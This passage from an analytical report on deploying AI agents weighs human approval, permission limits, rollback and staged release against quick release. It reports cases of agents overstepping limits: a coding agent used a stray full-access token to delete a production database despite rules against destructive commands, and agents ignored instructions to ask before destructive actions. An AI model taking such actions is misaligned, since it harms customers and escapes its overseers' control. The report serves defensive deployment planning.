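5. The volume's backups also became unavailable, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway eventually recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in a 27 April post quoted by Tom's Hardware.

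The two accounts differ about the token. Crane writes that Railway had no way to restrict what a token could do, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but the process of creating one didn't make the choice clear. In both accounts, PocketOS didn't know that it had left a token with full access where the agent could use it.

Railway's chief executive responded to the news with "We have evals for this." Railway continuously tests its own agent, which works with a specific set of tools and holds destructive changes for a person to review. If he meant those tests, they covered a different agent from PocketOS's, which came from Cursor and bypassed Railway's tools. Crane describes written rules against destructive commands but doesn't mention any tests by PocketOS, though the company may have run some.

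An evaluation could have caught this failure only if it had combined a credential problem, a stray token and a working copy of Railway's API. A team can add that case to its regression suite now, but few would have thought of it beforehand. A token restricted to web domains would have stopped the deletion, and a 48-hour delay or a separate backup would have made it easy to undo. These protections work however often an agent makes the mistake. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API.

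### What human approval can catch

The agents at Replit and PocketOS both had written instructions to ask before doing anything destructive. A model can ignore an instruction, so a company that relies on approval needs software that blocks the action until a person approves it, and that person still has to notice the mistake.

OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. Since the agent asked in only 92% of the cases that needed it, this estimate holds only if users catch nearly every mistake they are asked to approve. If they caught 70%, the reduction would be 0.92 × 0.70, or 64%. The test on 607 tasks can't show which figure is closer, because it measured how often the agent asked and not how carefully people read the question. On sensitive websites such as email, Operator also paused when the user became inactive or left the page, which kept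 a person present but didn't guarantee that they paid attention.

An attentive person may also lack the information to judge a request. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) quotes software executive Amit Shah, who points out that a person approving a security fix recommended by an AI tool sees the recommendation but not the systems the fix affects. Similarly, a nurse who sees only the finished insurance form cannot tell a wrong date from a right one. The approval screen should therefore show each entry beside its source in the patient's file.

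Wang, Wen and colleagues used an LLM to label which controls could have detected and acted on the fault in each of 95 failed runs. Human review could have done so in 31 runs (33%), according to these labels, and an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have done so in 70 (74%). Human review was never labelled the most direct control. The labels are judgements about what might have worked. The controls were not tested experimentally, and no people took part in the original runs.

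Approval also costs more as agents do more. The insurance agent makes six external changes per order, so 36,000 orders a year produce 216,000 approval requests. At two minutes each, nurses would need 7,200 hours to review them, at a cost of $720,000, more than twice the first-year cost of the full evaluation. At ten seconds each, the cost falls to $60,000, but that is too little time to compare a form with a patient's file.

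If only one request in 100 contains a mistake, the nurse may get used to approving requests. To test this, the company can mix 50 forms with known mistakes into the normal requests and count how many she rejects. The software blocks all 50 from going out, even if she approves them. If she rejects 40, her detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. The company can repeat the test with a different number of requests per hour to see when her attention slips.

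### Limits that don't depend on the agent's judgement

Other protections restrict what an agent can do or how much damage its mistakes cause. They need much less testing than the agent itself, but each has limits that matter more when the agent runs for a long time.

| Protection | Use for the insurance agent | Weakness in long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent reads files and drafts the form, and a nurse submits it | An early error can reach the draft and mislead the nurse |
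| Reversible actions | The software holds each form for 48 hours before sending it | The mistake may come to light after 48 hours, and every patient waits longer |
| Limits on spending or actions | Five messages and one submission per order | Many small, permitted actions can add up to a large harm |
| Staged release | The agent handles 1% of orders, then 10%, then all | Late results arrive after the company has moved to the next stage |
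| Rollback | The company restores an earlier state or an earlier version of the agent | Messages and forms that have gone out stay out |

Large American banks let authorised software read a customer's balance, but they don't let other companies' agents move money. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all took this position within one week in October. JPMorganChase and Schwab are building their own AI tools, so safety may not be the only motive. Bank of America is working with agent developers on rules about who is liable for mistakes.

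The account has to enforce limits on what the agent can do. Operator needed only to look up prices, but the reporter's login also allowed it to buy. A bank can avoid this problem by giving software a separate read-only connection, so that customers don't have to hand over their passwords.

Agents need a cap on total spending as well as a limit on each purchase. A limit of $50 per purchase would have allowed the $31 eggs, and an agent that made 40 purchases at that limit during a long errand would spend $2,000. If several agents share an account, the cap has to cover their combined spending.

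Staged release limits how many people a new fault can affect, but it doesn't make a rare fault easy to find. Suppose the insurance agent has a fault that affects one order in 1,000. If the company spends a month at each stage, the chance that the fault occurs at least once is 3% with 30 orders, 26% with 300 and 95% with all 3,000. The fault will probably first appear when the agent is handling every order. The company would also reach full release before it had all the insurers' decisions from the first stage.

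### Why restoring the agent may not undo the harm

Rollback can mean going back to an earlier version of the agent, which prevents further mistakes by the new version but doesn't correct past ones. It can also mean restoring the agent's state to an earlier point in a run. Wang, Wen and colleagues' annotator judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would probably have repeated it. In the other four, the error had already spread to information that several agents shared.

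Those runs took place in sandboxes, and in 92 of them no action touched a shared or outside system. Restoring a deployed agent is harder, because the outside world doesn't go back with it. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite research in which restored agents could repeat actions they had already completed, including payments. The insurance agent could submit a duplicate request in the same way:

1. The harness saves the agent's state after action 59, when the form is ready.
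2. At action 60, the agent submits the form. The insurer's website accepts it, but the harness crashes before it records the submission.
3. The harness restores the state from action 59, in which the form is still waiting.
4. The agent submits the form again, and the insurer now has two requests for the same patient.

Conventional software often prevents duplicates by attaching a key to each request so the receiving system can recognise a repeat. A key derived from the request's text may fail with an agent, because the model writes the request anew each time and may word it differently. The company should instead base the key on the order number, provided the insurer's website checks it. The harness can also look for an existing request before allowing a submission.

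Mistakes in long runs are harder to undo because later actions build on their effects. If the agent sends a clinic a wrong question at action 20, the clinic may change the patient's file in response, and the agent may use the changed file at action 50. To fix this, somebody has to contact the clinic, correct the file and find out what else depended on it.

### When quick release is worth the risk

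Delay can do harm too. In November 2026, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorganChase had outages within a few days of each other, and an internal communications system failed at the National Security Agency. Forlini reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the failures to rushed patches. AI models were finding security flaws quickly, and companies hurried to fix them before attackers could exploit them. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to do this work alongside 3,000 of its own staff.

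The cause of the outages is clearer for some banks than for others. Bank of America's chief executive blamed AI-related security patching (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Chase blamed a software bug, which may or may not have come from a patch (Dina, 2026, *Chase blames a software bug for Monday’s US online banking outages*). There is no sign that agents installed the patches on their own, but teams deploying an agent face the same choice between releasing quickly and testing carefully.

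Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit known flaws. He compares an outage to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse.

Whether to test a patch before installing it depends on the expected losses from an outage and from an attack during the delay. Suppose a patch has a 2% chance of causing a $1 million outage, and an attack through the flaw would cost $20 million. If each day of delay adds a 0.5% chance of an attack, waiting costs an average of $100,000 a day. A one-day test can save at most $20,000 on average, so the company should install the patch now and be ready to remove it. If the daily chance of an attack is only 0.02%, waiting a day costs an average of $4,000, and the test is worthwhile if it would catch more than a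 fifth of bad patches.

Another argument for early release is that live use reveals problems nobody thought to test for. Operator's egg purchase cost one user $31, and OpenAI said it was improving its transaction safeguards as a result. Railway also learned from the deletion at PocketOS, but its customer's data was at risk for days. A limited release is a good way to learn only if the company first caps the damage a mistake can do. Other companies learn from a failure only if somebody publishes what happened, which is why Rabanser and colleagues recommend a culture of reporting agent failures, as in aviation.

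An agent may also be better than the process it replaces, even if nobody has tested it thoroughly. Suppose clinic staff take five days over each insurance request and get 80% of them right, while the agent takes two days and gets 90% right. Delaying the launch for four weeks of testing would hold up about 2,800 requests by three days each and leave about 280 more of them with errors. The company can't assume the agent is better, but it could check by having a nurse grade 100 forms from staff and 100 from the agent without knowing which are which. At 15 minutes per form, this would take 50 hours, cost $5,000, and probably detect a large difference.

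The comparison also has to include severe failures. Clinic staff also sometimes send a file to the wrong place, but usually only one at a time, whereas a fault in an agent can affect every similar order until somebody notices.

Agents may be able to provide much of the benefit of speed without the riskiest permissions. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) gives the example of a client in Hong Kong who emails the bank BNY at 2 a.m. New York time about a transfer that hasn't settled. An agent can read the email and find the records immediately without permission to send money.

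The case for quick release is therefore strongest when a mistake does little harm, the company can undo it, and the company will learn of it quickly. Within one insurance order, the answer varies from action to action:

| Action | Harm from a mistake | Can the company undo it? | When does it find out? | Reasonable basis for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a form for a nurse to check and submit | A few minutes of extra work | Yes | The same day | A spot-check, then a limited release |
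| Ask the clinic for a missing date | Confusion and a short delay | Mostly, with a correction | Within days | A small test, with the recipient fixed by software |
| Submit the form | Delayed treatment | Partly, through a correction or an appeal | After up to two months | A full evaluation of the success rate |
| Send a patient's file | A breach of privacy | No | Possibly never | Software that restricts the recipient, plus tests for rare failures |

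A company should apply this to everything the agent's access allows, not just the intended task. PocketOS gave its agent routine work in a test environment, which would belong near the top of the table, but the token in the unrelated file allowed it to delete the production database. An agent on a long run has more chances to find such access and meets more obstacles that might lead it to use it. Before a quick release, the company should therefore search the agent's working environment for passwords and tokens and remove any that the task doesn't need.
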